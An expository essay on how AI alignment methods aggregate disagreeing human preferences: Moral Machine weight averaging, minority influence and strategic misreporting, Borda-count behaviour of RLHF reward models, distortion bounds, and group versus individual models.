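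The design of the tests on artificial voters favoured averaging, because the voters' weights were scattered around one common mean. In such a population, more than half the voters prefer whichever of two options the mean weights favour, so with enough voters the two methods must agree. A typical dilemma would still split these voters roughly 65% to 35%, but different people would lose each time. Fewer than one in twenty would typically disagree with the averaged weights more often than they agreed. A population in which the same minority kept losing would have been a harder test of averaging.

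### Two groups with different weights

Feffer and Heidari studied that harder case with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same weights. A list of weights can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one axis for each feature. Only the arrow's direction affects which option scores highest, because doubling every weight doubles every score. Feffer and Heidari gave all the arrows the same length.

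Suppose 70% of people care only about how many children a car spares, and 30% care only about how many elderly people it spares, so the two groups' preference vectors are at 90 degrees. Averaging everyone's weights gives 0.7 to each child and 0.3 to each elderly person. A car using these weights spares one child rather than one or two elderly people, but it spares three elderly people (0.9) rather than one child (0.7). The minority therefore wins some disputes, whereas it would lose all of them under a simple majority vote.

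To calculate how many, Feffer and Heidari assumed that dilemmas are evenly spread, meaning that the difference between the two options is equally likely to point in any direction. An arrow gives one choice for differences on its own side of a line drawn at right angles to it, and the other choice for the rest. If the arrow turns, the line turns with it, and the choice changes only for the differences the line passes over. Two arrows therefore give different choices on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

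The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. Whenever it disagrees with the majority, it must agree with the minority, so:

minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

If a is the minority's share of the population and φ is the angle between the groups, the average turns away from the majority by an angle t, where:

tan t = a sin φ / (1 − a + a cos φ)

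In the example, tan t = 0.3 / 0.7, so t is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26%, of disputes. The table gives the results for a 30% minority at other angles.

| Angle between groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Turn of the average | Disputes the minority wins | All decisions the minority agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% | 76% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% | 63% |
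| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% | 27% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% | 10% |

When the two groups' arrows are 60 degrees apart, the minority wins almost its proportional share of disputes. As the angle grows, more of the minority's arrow points directly against the majority's and cancels out, and the average points mostly in the majority's direction. When the arrows are opposite, the minority wins no disputes. Averaging therefore gives a minority the least influence when it disagrees with the majority most often. Smaller minorities also lose proportionally more. At 90 degrees, a minority of 10% wins only 7% of disputes.

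### Moving the average by misreporting

People who know how the averaging works may be able to shift the result by misreporting their preferences. Feffer and Heidari modelled this as a game in which each group reports an arrow of the standard length and tries to bring the average as close as possible to its true preferences. They proved that the minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported arrow by at most:

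arcsin(a / (1 − a))

A minority of 30% can turn the average away from the majority's arrow by at most 25.4 degrees, and a minority of 10% by at most 6.4 degrees. The minority achieves the maximum by reporting an arrow at right angles to the resulting average.

If the majority reports its preferences truthfully, the minority can gain by misreporting its own. When the two groups' arrows are 60 degrees apart, a minority of 30% can raise the share of disputes it wins from 28% to 42%, more than its share of the population, by exaggerating its differences from the majority. At 150 degrees, it does better by reporting a more moderate view than it holds, which raises its share from 12.5% to 17% because less of its arrow cancels out.

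However, the majority can also misreport, and because it is larger, it can always cancel the minority's influence. In the example with children and elderly people, the majority could report a weight of about 0.90 per child and −0.43 per elderly person, as if it wanted elderly people to die. The average weight on elderly people would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero, so the car would ignore them.

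In this case, the minority does best by continuing to report its true preferences, so neither group can gain by changing its report. This is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which each group settles on one definite report. Feffer and Heidari proved that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium.

An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true preferences is less than 180° − arcsin(a / (1 − a)), where a is the minority's share. The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and 125 degrees for one of 45%, so there is no equilibrium when the groups are nearly opposed, or when they are far apart and similar in size. The majority cancels the minority's pull to one side by shifting its own reports to the other. If the groups are nearly opposed, the minority can respond by pulling the average the other way, since turning it in either direction brings it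 closer to the minority's position. The majority then has to shift back, and the reports never settle. The theorem does not determine who would win disputes in that case.

Feffer and Heidari argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate their misreporting, provided each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Moral Machine visitors did not have this information, and they answered dilemmas instead of reporting weights. Misreporting is more plausible on a small panel whose members know each other's views.

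Averaging is also more dangerous if people can report arrows of any length. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest annotator can ruin the result of an existing method that maximises average welfare. In their example, the annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Suppose nine people give sparing a child a weight of +1 and a tenth gives it −1, for an average of +0.8. If the tenth also claims a weight of 20 on sparing cats, the average weight on cats is 2, and the car will spare an elderly person with a cat rather than a child. With arrows of equal length, one person in ten could turn the average by at most 6.4 degrees.

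Preventing all such manipulation can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a method that never rewards dishonesty achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators.

### What the length of an arrow means

Noothigattu and colleagues did not scale everyone's weights to the same overall size before averaging them. Their model assumes the same amount of random variation in everyone's answers, so the overall size of a person's weights reflects how consistently they choose. Under this model, if a visitor swerves 93% of the time in some dilemma, doubling all their weights would raise that to 99.9%.

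The length of a group's arrow has a large effect on the outcome. The next table shows the share of disputes that a 30% minority wins when its arrow is half as long as the majority's, equally long, or twice as long.

| Angle between groups | Half as long | Equally long | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 16% | 28% | 46% |
| 90° | 13% | 26% | 45% |
| 150° | 5% | 12.5% | 39% |

If the groups are exactly opposed, the averaged weights match one group's preferences on every choice. They match the minority's once its arrow is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as long as the majority's. Unequal lengths can therefore produce a tyranny of the minority, as when Chloe's −4 outweighed Ana and Ben.

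The lengths of the weight vectors in the Moral Machine system are hard to interpret. Most visitors gave fewer answers than there are features, so some set of weights can usually reproduce all of a person's answers, and the best-fitting weights are then infinitely large. Noothigattu and colleagues describe no cap or penalty to keep the weights finite, so the length of a visitor's vector may depend largely on when the fitting program stopped.

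Making all arrows equally long solves this problem. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) does this on the grounds that rankings do not reveal the scale of a person's preferences. But equal lengths also remove any information about who has more at stake, which matters if the aim is to maximise welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to defend adding up people's scores. The theorem shows that society's score must be a weighted sum of individual scores under certain conditions, one of which is that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. It does not determine how much each person should count, so a designer who averages has to decide that separately.

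Another way to standardise the arrows is to make each person's weights add up to 1, as Zilberstein and colleagues did. Someone who cares about only one of the six objectives then has an arrow of length 1, while someone who values all six equally has an arrow of length 0.41. The first person therefore pulls the average more than twice as hard as the second. But because all the weights are zero or positive, no two respondents' arrows can be more than 90 degrees apart, which rules out the cases where averaging treats minorities worst.

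### Divided groups and uneven dilemmas

Members of real groups disagree with each other, which shortens the group's average arrow. Suppose each half of the majority leans 60 degrees away from the group's central view, in opposite directions unrelated to its dispute with the minority. The majority's average arrow is then half as long. If the two groups' central views are 90 degrees apart, a united minority of 30% would win 45% of the disputes between those views, instead of 26%. If the minority were divided in this way and the majority united, the minority would win 13%. Feffer and Heidari correctly say that variation within groups does not make the problem disappear, but it can raise or lower the minority's share of wins.

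The assumption about dilemmas matters just as much. If every dilemma sets one child against one elderly person, the minority that cares only about elderly people loses every time, although the formula predicts it will win 26% of disputes. If every dilemma sets one child against three elderly people, the minority always wins. The Moral Machine's dilemmas are not evenly spread, since many are designed to set old against young or men against women. If the two sides differ in the same single respect in every dilemma, any fixed set of weights will favour the same side every time, so it cannot divide the victories between two opposed groups.

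Truthful averaging works without anyone knowing the group sizes, but the result depends on who answers. If a minority makes up 30% of the population but only 15% of respondents, the share of disputes it wins when the two groups' weights are 90 degrees apart falls from 26% to 11%. Knowing the group sizes matters more when the majority misreports its preferences to cancel the minority's influence. In the same example, if the majority thinks the minority is only 20% of the population, it will not shift its reported weights far enough, and the minority will still win about 12% of disputes.

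### How far apart are real people?

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between fitted weight vectors in several datasets, after scaling the vectors to equal length. For the Moral Machine, the average angle was 21 degrees and the largest was 54. However, each vector represented the pooled answers of one of 137 countries, so these figures do not show how much individuals disagree. Among the 404 people in the kidney study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, the average angle was 57 degrees and the largest was 147. If two groups were 57 degrees apart and everyone within each group had the same weights, averaging would let a 30% minority win about 28% of the disputes between them. The typical disagreement in this study is therefore mild enough for averaging to be nearly proportional.

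Baharav and colleagues also compared ordinary averaging with four other methods, including one that averages directions instead of weights. On the full datasets, all five gave very similar results and easily met the researchers' standard of proportionality, which requires that people who make up a given share of the population agree with at least that share of the decisions. But the researchers counted each kidney respondent as a separate type, so the standard required each one to agree with only 1/404 of the decisions. With ordinary averaging, the worst-off respondent agreed with 134 times that share, but this was still only 33% of the decisions, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

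The results were much worse when Baharav and colleagues kept only a patient's history of alcoholism and criminal record, the two features on which respondents' directions varied most. Some respondents then had exactly opposite preferences. With ordinary averaging, the worst-off respondent agreed with fewer than 0.1% of the decisions, and averaging directions raised this only to about 0.8%. The researchers chose these features to create disagreement, so the result does not describe typical kidney decisions, but it does apply to choices between patients who are alike in every other respect. Respondents who disagree with the decisions in those cases may look close to the majority when all eight features count.

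## What does standard reward-model training do when people disagree?

A developer training a standard reward model fits one set of scores to everybody's answers, without estimating individual weights that could be averaged as in the Moral Machine system. When people disagree, the fitting procedure determines whose answers prevail. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail of the estimation.

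### What the fitted scores reproduce

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether euthanasia is ever right, and annotators compare three replies. One says yes, one sets out both sides, and one refuses to discuss it. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the replies in that order. The other 40%, who think euthanasia is wrong, rank the balanced reply first, the refusal second and "yes" last. Annotators always choose the reply they rank higher, and they see each pair equally often.

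| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes over balanced | 60% | 42% |
| Yes over refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Balanced over refusal | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three percentages wrong and even predicts the wrong winner in the first row, because no single list of scores can produce these answers. But it gets each reply's average win rate right. "Yes" wins 60% of its comparisons in the data, and (42 + 78) / 2 = 60% in the model. The balanced reply wins 70% in both, and the refusal wins 20%.

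This always happens when each reply can have its own score. If the model predicted too few wins for a reply, raising that reply's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit every reply's predicted win rate matches its actual one. A reply that wins more often must then have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues give the short proof and trace the matching of win rates to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

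A reply's average win rate is its Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) states the theorem for RLHF that one reply scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The paper treats disagreement as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who gave each answer.

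The theorem assumes unlimited data and a score for each reply that can be set independently. Real reward models use the same parameters to score all replies, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can score one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

The balanced reply wins in the example, although most annotators prefer "yes" to it. "Yes" might also have the higher average utility (the value people place on an option). If the majority values "yes" at 10, the balanced reply at 1 and the third reply at 0, and the minority values them at 0, 2 and 1, "yes" averages 6 and the balanced reply 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank options differently from the majority and the average even when those two agree on every pair. In this example, the minority gets its first choice.

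### How the strength of a preference gets lost

With only two options, the one chosen more often wins the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 5 points. If they answer without noise, A gets 60% of the answers and wins. A's average utility minus B's is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so a system that averaged utilities would choose B.

In this case, a true average would have protected the minority, though people often blame averaging for RLHF's treatment of minorities. RLHF overrides the minority here because it counts answers without considering how much each person has at stake.

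Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. If 80% of users lose 1 point from a mention and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 points on average, even though four out of five would say they prefer not to see it.

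They also proved that when people answer without noise, an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks, where each rank is the share of all options that one person likes less. This average ignores how strongly people feel. Someone for whom an option would be a catastrophe and someone who finds it slightly worse than the rest both rank it last, so they contribute the same number.

Noisy answers contain some information about how strongly people prefer an option. If people in the 60/40 case follow the Bradley–Terry model, majority members choose A only 73% of the time, while minority members choose B more than 99% of the time. A then gets 44% of all answers and B wins, because the majority's weaker preference makes its answers less consistent. But the fitted gap is −0.24, far from the true average of −1.4. The result also depends on how noisy the answers are. If the same people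 answered more consistently, as if every gap were 1.7 times as large, A would win again.

Intensity also has a limited effect, because the most a minority can do is choose B every time. If the majority prefers A by 1 point, a minority of less than about 32% loses the count no matter how strongly it prefers B. In the Pell Grant example, at least 58% of the answers would still go against mentioning the grant, even if it were worth a thousand points to each student who needed it.

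Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model does rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This assumption might roughly hold for random lapses of attention, but it describes moral disagreement poorly, because moral disagreement tends to concentrate on particular options. For example, annotators may all value a reply about the weather similarly but split into two camps over a reply about euthanasia.

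Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that counting intensity risks catering to the people with the most extreme preferences. If 95% of users gain 1 point from a biology lesson that mentions evolution and 5% lose 30, the average favours leaving evolution out. A developer who wants to average utilities has to decide whether to take the 30 at face value. Developers could not average utilities from ordinary comparison data anyway, since anonymous answers do not in general reveal average utility.

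### The winner can depend on which replies were compared

In the euthanasia example, the balanced reply wins only because the data include the refusal, which no annotator ranks first. Without the refusal, annotators would compare only "yes" and the balanced reply, and "yes" would win 60% to 40%, even though nobody's preference between those two had changed.

Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the data contain four paraphrases of "yes", which annotators like equally, along with the balanced reply and the refusal. Each paraphrase now wins 54% of its comparisons and the balanced reply 52%, so "yes" ranks first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for chatbots, because developers sample the candidate replies from a language model that may word the same answer in many ways. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that have many near-copies, but the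 designer has to specify how similar two replies must be to count as near-copies.

The ranking also depends on how the labels are prepared. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first keep only the majority's choice from each comparison. The reward model then ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. "Yes" beats both of the other replies 60% to 40%, so it now ranks first. It replaces the minority's first choice, even though it is the reply the minority likes least.

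Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, with three groups of users of equal size. The first three rows show how much each group values each length. The last row shows the Borda count if users follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
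| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins narrowly, though it has the lowest average value. With noiseless answers, its win rate would be 67%. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. Halpern and colleagues describe it more favourably, as a preference for compromises that no group strongly objects to, but they note the old criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. There is a good case for the compromise in this example, because the medium summary gives every group something, while a long or short one leaves two of the three groups with nothing.

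To see whether real opinions produce such cases, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers sorted respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning, and estimated how much each group valued each answer. They then calculated which answer a reward model would score highest if it learned from comparisons between the four. When all answers were sampled equally often, it was the third answer, which every group ranked second or third. The answer with the highest average reward was "not at all likely". Shifting 20% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change which answer the model scored highest.

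The researchers picked that question as an illustration. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, they found that a change in sampling could alter the ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, shifting 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Collecting more answers would not help, since the effect remains with unlimited data. However, the study treats each political group as a single type of person, and a survey answer is not quite the same as a reply whose consequences someone has to accept.

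### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the standard reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's answers. To measure how badly a chatbot that pleases this user can serve real users, they use distortion, which is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best possible average utility for every population.

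If each person's utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, majority members in the 60/40 case might value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while minority members value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is then 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, which is 3.3 times as high, so a method that picks A delivers less than a third of the available welfare.

How much a method must lose depends on β, a number that says how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. If each person gives one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

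(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people's answers become more reliable, because reliable answers reveal less about how strong a preference is. In the 60/40 case, the majority's hesitation showed that its preference was weak. Someone with a β of 10 who values one option 0.5 more than another chooses it more than 99% of the time, so their answers barely distinguish a moderate preference from an overwhelming one.

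Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. When β is large, its distortion is at least about twice as high, even if training can move the chatbot any distance from its original behaviour. Developers usually limit that movement, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If the two replies in a comparison are sampled in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in the annotators' pooled comparisons, rather than giving each reply a score.

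These are worst cases, and populations constructed for a proof may look nothing like real annotators. Low distortion also doesn't guarantee anything to a minority, because distortion concerns average utility for the whole population, which can be high while a small group does badly. With two options and no limit on how far training can go, the Nash method also picks whichever option gets more than half of the answers, so it chooses A in the noiseless 60/40 case, as the other methods do.

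Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this last problem in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* by extending the guarantee to each group in a list, where groups may overlap. Their method can vary its replies according to the groups that a user's account information places them in. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per respondent for training. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the Nash method. If almost every member of a group shares a favourite reply, and the chatbot is allowed to give that reply every time, the group loses almost nothing. But if knowing people's groups doesn't help predict their preferences, the guarantee can't be better than the one in the table. For example, a moral minority spread evenly across age groups would gain nothing from a list of age groups.

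### When one group outnumbers the other

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far a single reward model must be from the one that would suit a particular group. This minimum distance grows with how distinctive the group's answers are and with the share of the population that belongs to other groups. They then derive a minimum loss in how well the trained chatbot serves the group. The last step of the published proof omits a square, so the guaranteed loss is smaller than the published formula gives, though still above zero. A group's size affects the minimum distance less than one might expect. With two groups, shrinking one from half of the population to one in eleven raises its minimum distance by a factor of only 1.8.

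Their experiment shows a sharper effect. GPT-4 simulated the users, and the researchers trained a single reward model on data with different ratios of majority to minority users. The first two results columns are theirs, and the last weights those results by group size.

| Ratio | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
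| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss of accuracy occurs by the two-to-one ratio, where accuracy on its choices has fallen by more than 20 percentage points, to slightly below chance. The majority gains only about five points between the first row and the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy over all users would see almost the same figure at ten to one as at one to one, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

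The researchers also used these reward models to train chatbots, and had GPT-4 compare them with the original chatbot on 50 prompts. In all three datasets, the chatbot trained at ten to one won only 45% or 46% of the comparisons judged by the minority's standard, so the minority seemed slightly worse off than with the original chatbot. That conclusion is tentative because, with so few prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points.

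In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The trained model wrote reviews that were positive and long. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied everyone, because each group was indifferent to what the other cared about. A minority's preference can therefore go unmet even when meeting it would not make the majority worse off.

The reinforcement learning that follows can widen the gap. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the original chatbot gives each reply half of the time. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41 × s), where s is the strength of optimisation. At a strength of 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, which matches its support among annotators. At a strength of 10,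 it gives A 98% of the time, even though 40% of annotators preferred B.

### Preferences about style and preferences about morals

The simulated groups in these experiments disagreed about style, not morals. In the dataset behind the accuracy table, one group wanted replies a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted replies only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The other two datasets contrasted concise with informative replies, and friendly with unfriendly ones. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* also simulated only stylistic preferences, for concise, detailed or technical replies. It reports accuracies of about 41% for two "minority" groups and 56% for a "majority", but all three groups had 20 raters, so the difference can't come from one group outnumbering the others.

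The Borda theorem holds whatever people disagree about, so the mechanism should carry over to moral questions, but the size of the effect may not. A simulated user who follows one instruction always rejects the other group's replies for the same reason, whereas people who disagree about euthanasia may agree on most other questions a chatbot gets.

Siththaranjan and colleagues study a case closer to moral preferences, using a public dataset of human judgments from Anthropic. For about half of the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful reply, and for the rest, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

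| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A model trained on pooled data from the two standards still preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of cases. A very helpful answer to a dangerous request can win enough comparisons on helpfulness to make up for those it loses on harmlessness. This shows that a firm objection to harm can be outweighed in pooled data, but it isn't evidence about moral minorities either, because the conflict came from the annotators' instructions rather than their own convictions. In models that store a spread of scores for each reply, the replies themselves explained at least 0.77 of the variation on each half of the data, but only 0.53 on the combined data. A developer could use such a drop as a warning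 that the data mix different standards, even with no record of who used which.

### Does pooled feedback still describe how developers train chatbots?

RLHF with a single reward model remains the standard account of alignment in research. A June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues still presents it as the most notable way to align a chatbot using human feedback, and Brodkey and colleagues take it as one of their starting points in October 2026. But developers now also shape their models with written principles, which need not follow the majority of annotators.

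OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), citing models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Its five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its models. It adds that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that the company is exploring new training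 methods to help them learn its principles.

The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, not its training procedure, so outsiders can't work out from it how much annotators' pooled comparisons still influence the finished model. The Borda theorem therefore describes one component of current training with some precision, but may explain little about how a chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic answers a particular moral question.

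Written principles can protect a minority where counting answers can't. A principle of supporting human agency would probably favour the balanced reply about euthanasia whether 60% or 95% of annotators preferred "yes", and whichever other replies they saw. The protection depends on who writes the principles and who interprets them. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution also aggregates people's preferences, but over principles instead of replies, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict. Both camps in the euthanasia example could accept "minimise harm" and disagree about which reply does so. If a developer settles such cases by asking annotators which reply follows the principle better, and fits one reward model to their answers, the Borda count still determines the outcome.

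## Do averages over countries or social groups hide the individuals in them?

A developer who doesn't want to pool everyone's answers could fit a separate model for each country, age group or political party. This works well if people mostly agree with their own group and disagree with outsiders. But if most of the disagreement is within groups, the group averages will still hide most of it.

### Different averages, overlapping people

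Suppose two countries are equally large, and in each the weights on sparing a child rather than an elderly person follow a normal distribution.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Standard deviation within the country | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People who favour the child | 84% | 66% |

With exact measurements from 10,000 people in each country, the gap of 0.6 between the means would be more than 40 standard errors wide, too large to attribute to chance. But the gap is small compared with the differences among people within each country. The variance between the countries is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance within each is 1, so nationality accounts for 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, of the total. A random person from country B favours the child more strongly than a random person from country A about one time in three.

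Separate models for the two countries would not change the outcome of a simple dilemma between one child and one elderly person. Both averages favour the child, so the 16% who disagree in country A and the 34% who disagree in country B still would not get the outcome they prefer. A group model helps people who disagree with the overall average if their own group's average favours their choice. It can also help when a dilemma involves several features, because the outcome then depends on the size of each weight.

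Groups can also have the same average but different views. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment attacking laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Eight people rated how offensive it was from 1 to 5. The four men chose 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the four women chose 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the men nearly agree and the women's ratings span the whole scale. Eight people are too few to generalize about men and women, but the same thing can happen in larger groups.

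### How the Moral Machine team grouped countries

The best-known group averages in this field are those of the three "moral clusters" of countries in the Moral Machine experiment. Awad and colleagues calculated how much each of nine factors changes the probability of sparing someone, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Worldwide, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors chose the young about 75% of the time.

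The team then described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine scores. They rescaled the scores so that each factor varied equally across countries, and grouped the countries with Ward's method. This method starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young is weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women.

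These groupings probably reflect real differences between countries. The same clusters appeared among visitors who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so language does not explain them. Countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to those of the United States, with a correlation of 0.49.

However, the clusters don't show how much individuals disagree. Each country enters the analysis as nine averages, and the same averages would give the same result however much its people disagreed. Rescaling also hides the size of the differences between countries. If the scores for age had a standard deviation of 0.1 across countries, a country one standard deviation below the worldwide figure would stand out on a chart of rescaled scores, but its visitors would still choose the young about 70% of the time. Ward's method also produces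 clusters from any data, even data with no natural gaps. It gave a country with 101 respondents as much influence as one with 448,125.

Awad and colleagues also looked at individuals, using 492,921 visitors who filled in the survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. No trait changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. Being male, for example, lowered the preference for sparing women by 0.06. When the team split visitors into two groups by each trait, both groups always favored the same side.

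They conclude that individual variations are not essential information for policymakers. If this means all individual differences, the conclusion is too strong, because the analysis covers only differences that follow these six traits. About a quarter of choices between young and old favoured the old, and the people who made them may be spread across both sexes, all ages and all parties. The angles that Baharav and colleagues measured fit this explanation, as they were much wider between individuals in the kidney study than between countries in the Moral Machine. However, the two studies used different dilemmas, and the individual estimates are noisier.

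*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compares language models with the World Values Survey and a Pew survey. In these surveys, country averages vary most on sexual and family matters. The models understated this variation and rated most behaviour as more acceptable than people did. A single model for the world would therefore lose real differences between countries on these topics.

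A national norm of etiquette can hide disagreement among the people who live with it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked people in five countries whether someone should follow a local custom or a conflicting personal preference, such as starting to eat before the host does. Participants agreed with each other least when judging situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues take this as a sign of pluralism within cultures. Alternatively, insiders may know exceptions to the custom that outsiders don't. Either way, a model that learned the custom from outsiders would make the country look more uniform than it is.

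### Can a person's traits predict their judgments?

Inferring something about an individual from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Researchers mostly test the error in such inferences on ratings of text, for which they have many answers from people whose traits they know.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses 111,780 judgments from 5,002 American annotators on whether online comments are toxic. Its basic model has a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator. A second version adds a layer for each social group, and a third adds the same layers but assigns annotators to the groups at random. The scores below are out of 100 and weight the "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels equally.

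| Annotators | Individual layers only | Real groups added | Random groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Grouping people by gender, age, education or sexual orientation gave no significant improvement over grouping them at random. But every annotator had supplied at least 20 judgments, so the individual layers could already capture most of what a group label would add. The result does not settle whether these traits help predict the judgments of someone who has not answered yet.

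*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examined this question, among others, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators. The annotators rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment, and chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and a number identifying the annotator.

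For annotators in the training data, traits somewhat improved predictions for new texts. The identity number improved them much more, and adding traits to it helped almost nothing further. For new annotators, traits barely improved on the text alone. The earlier benefit came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, because the model had used the combination to identify the person. There was no consistent benefit for annotators with common combinations.

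However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein in which adding annotators' traits to the text improved predictions, while adding their identity numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Both of Orlikowski's studies used only American annotators, so they don't show how well nationality predicts judgments.

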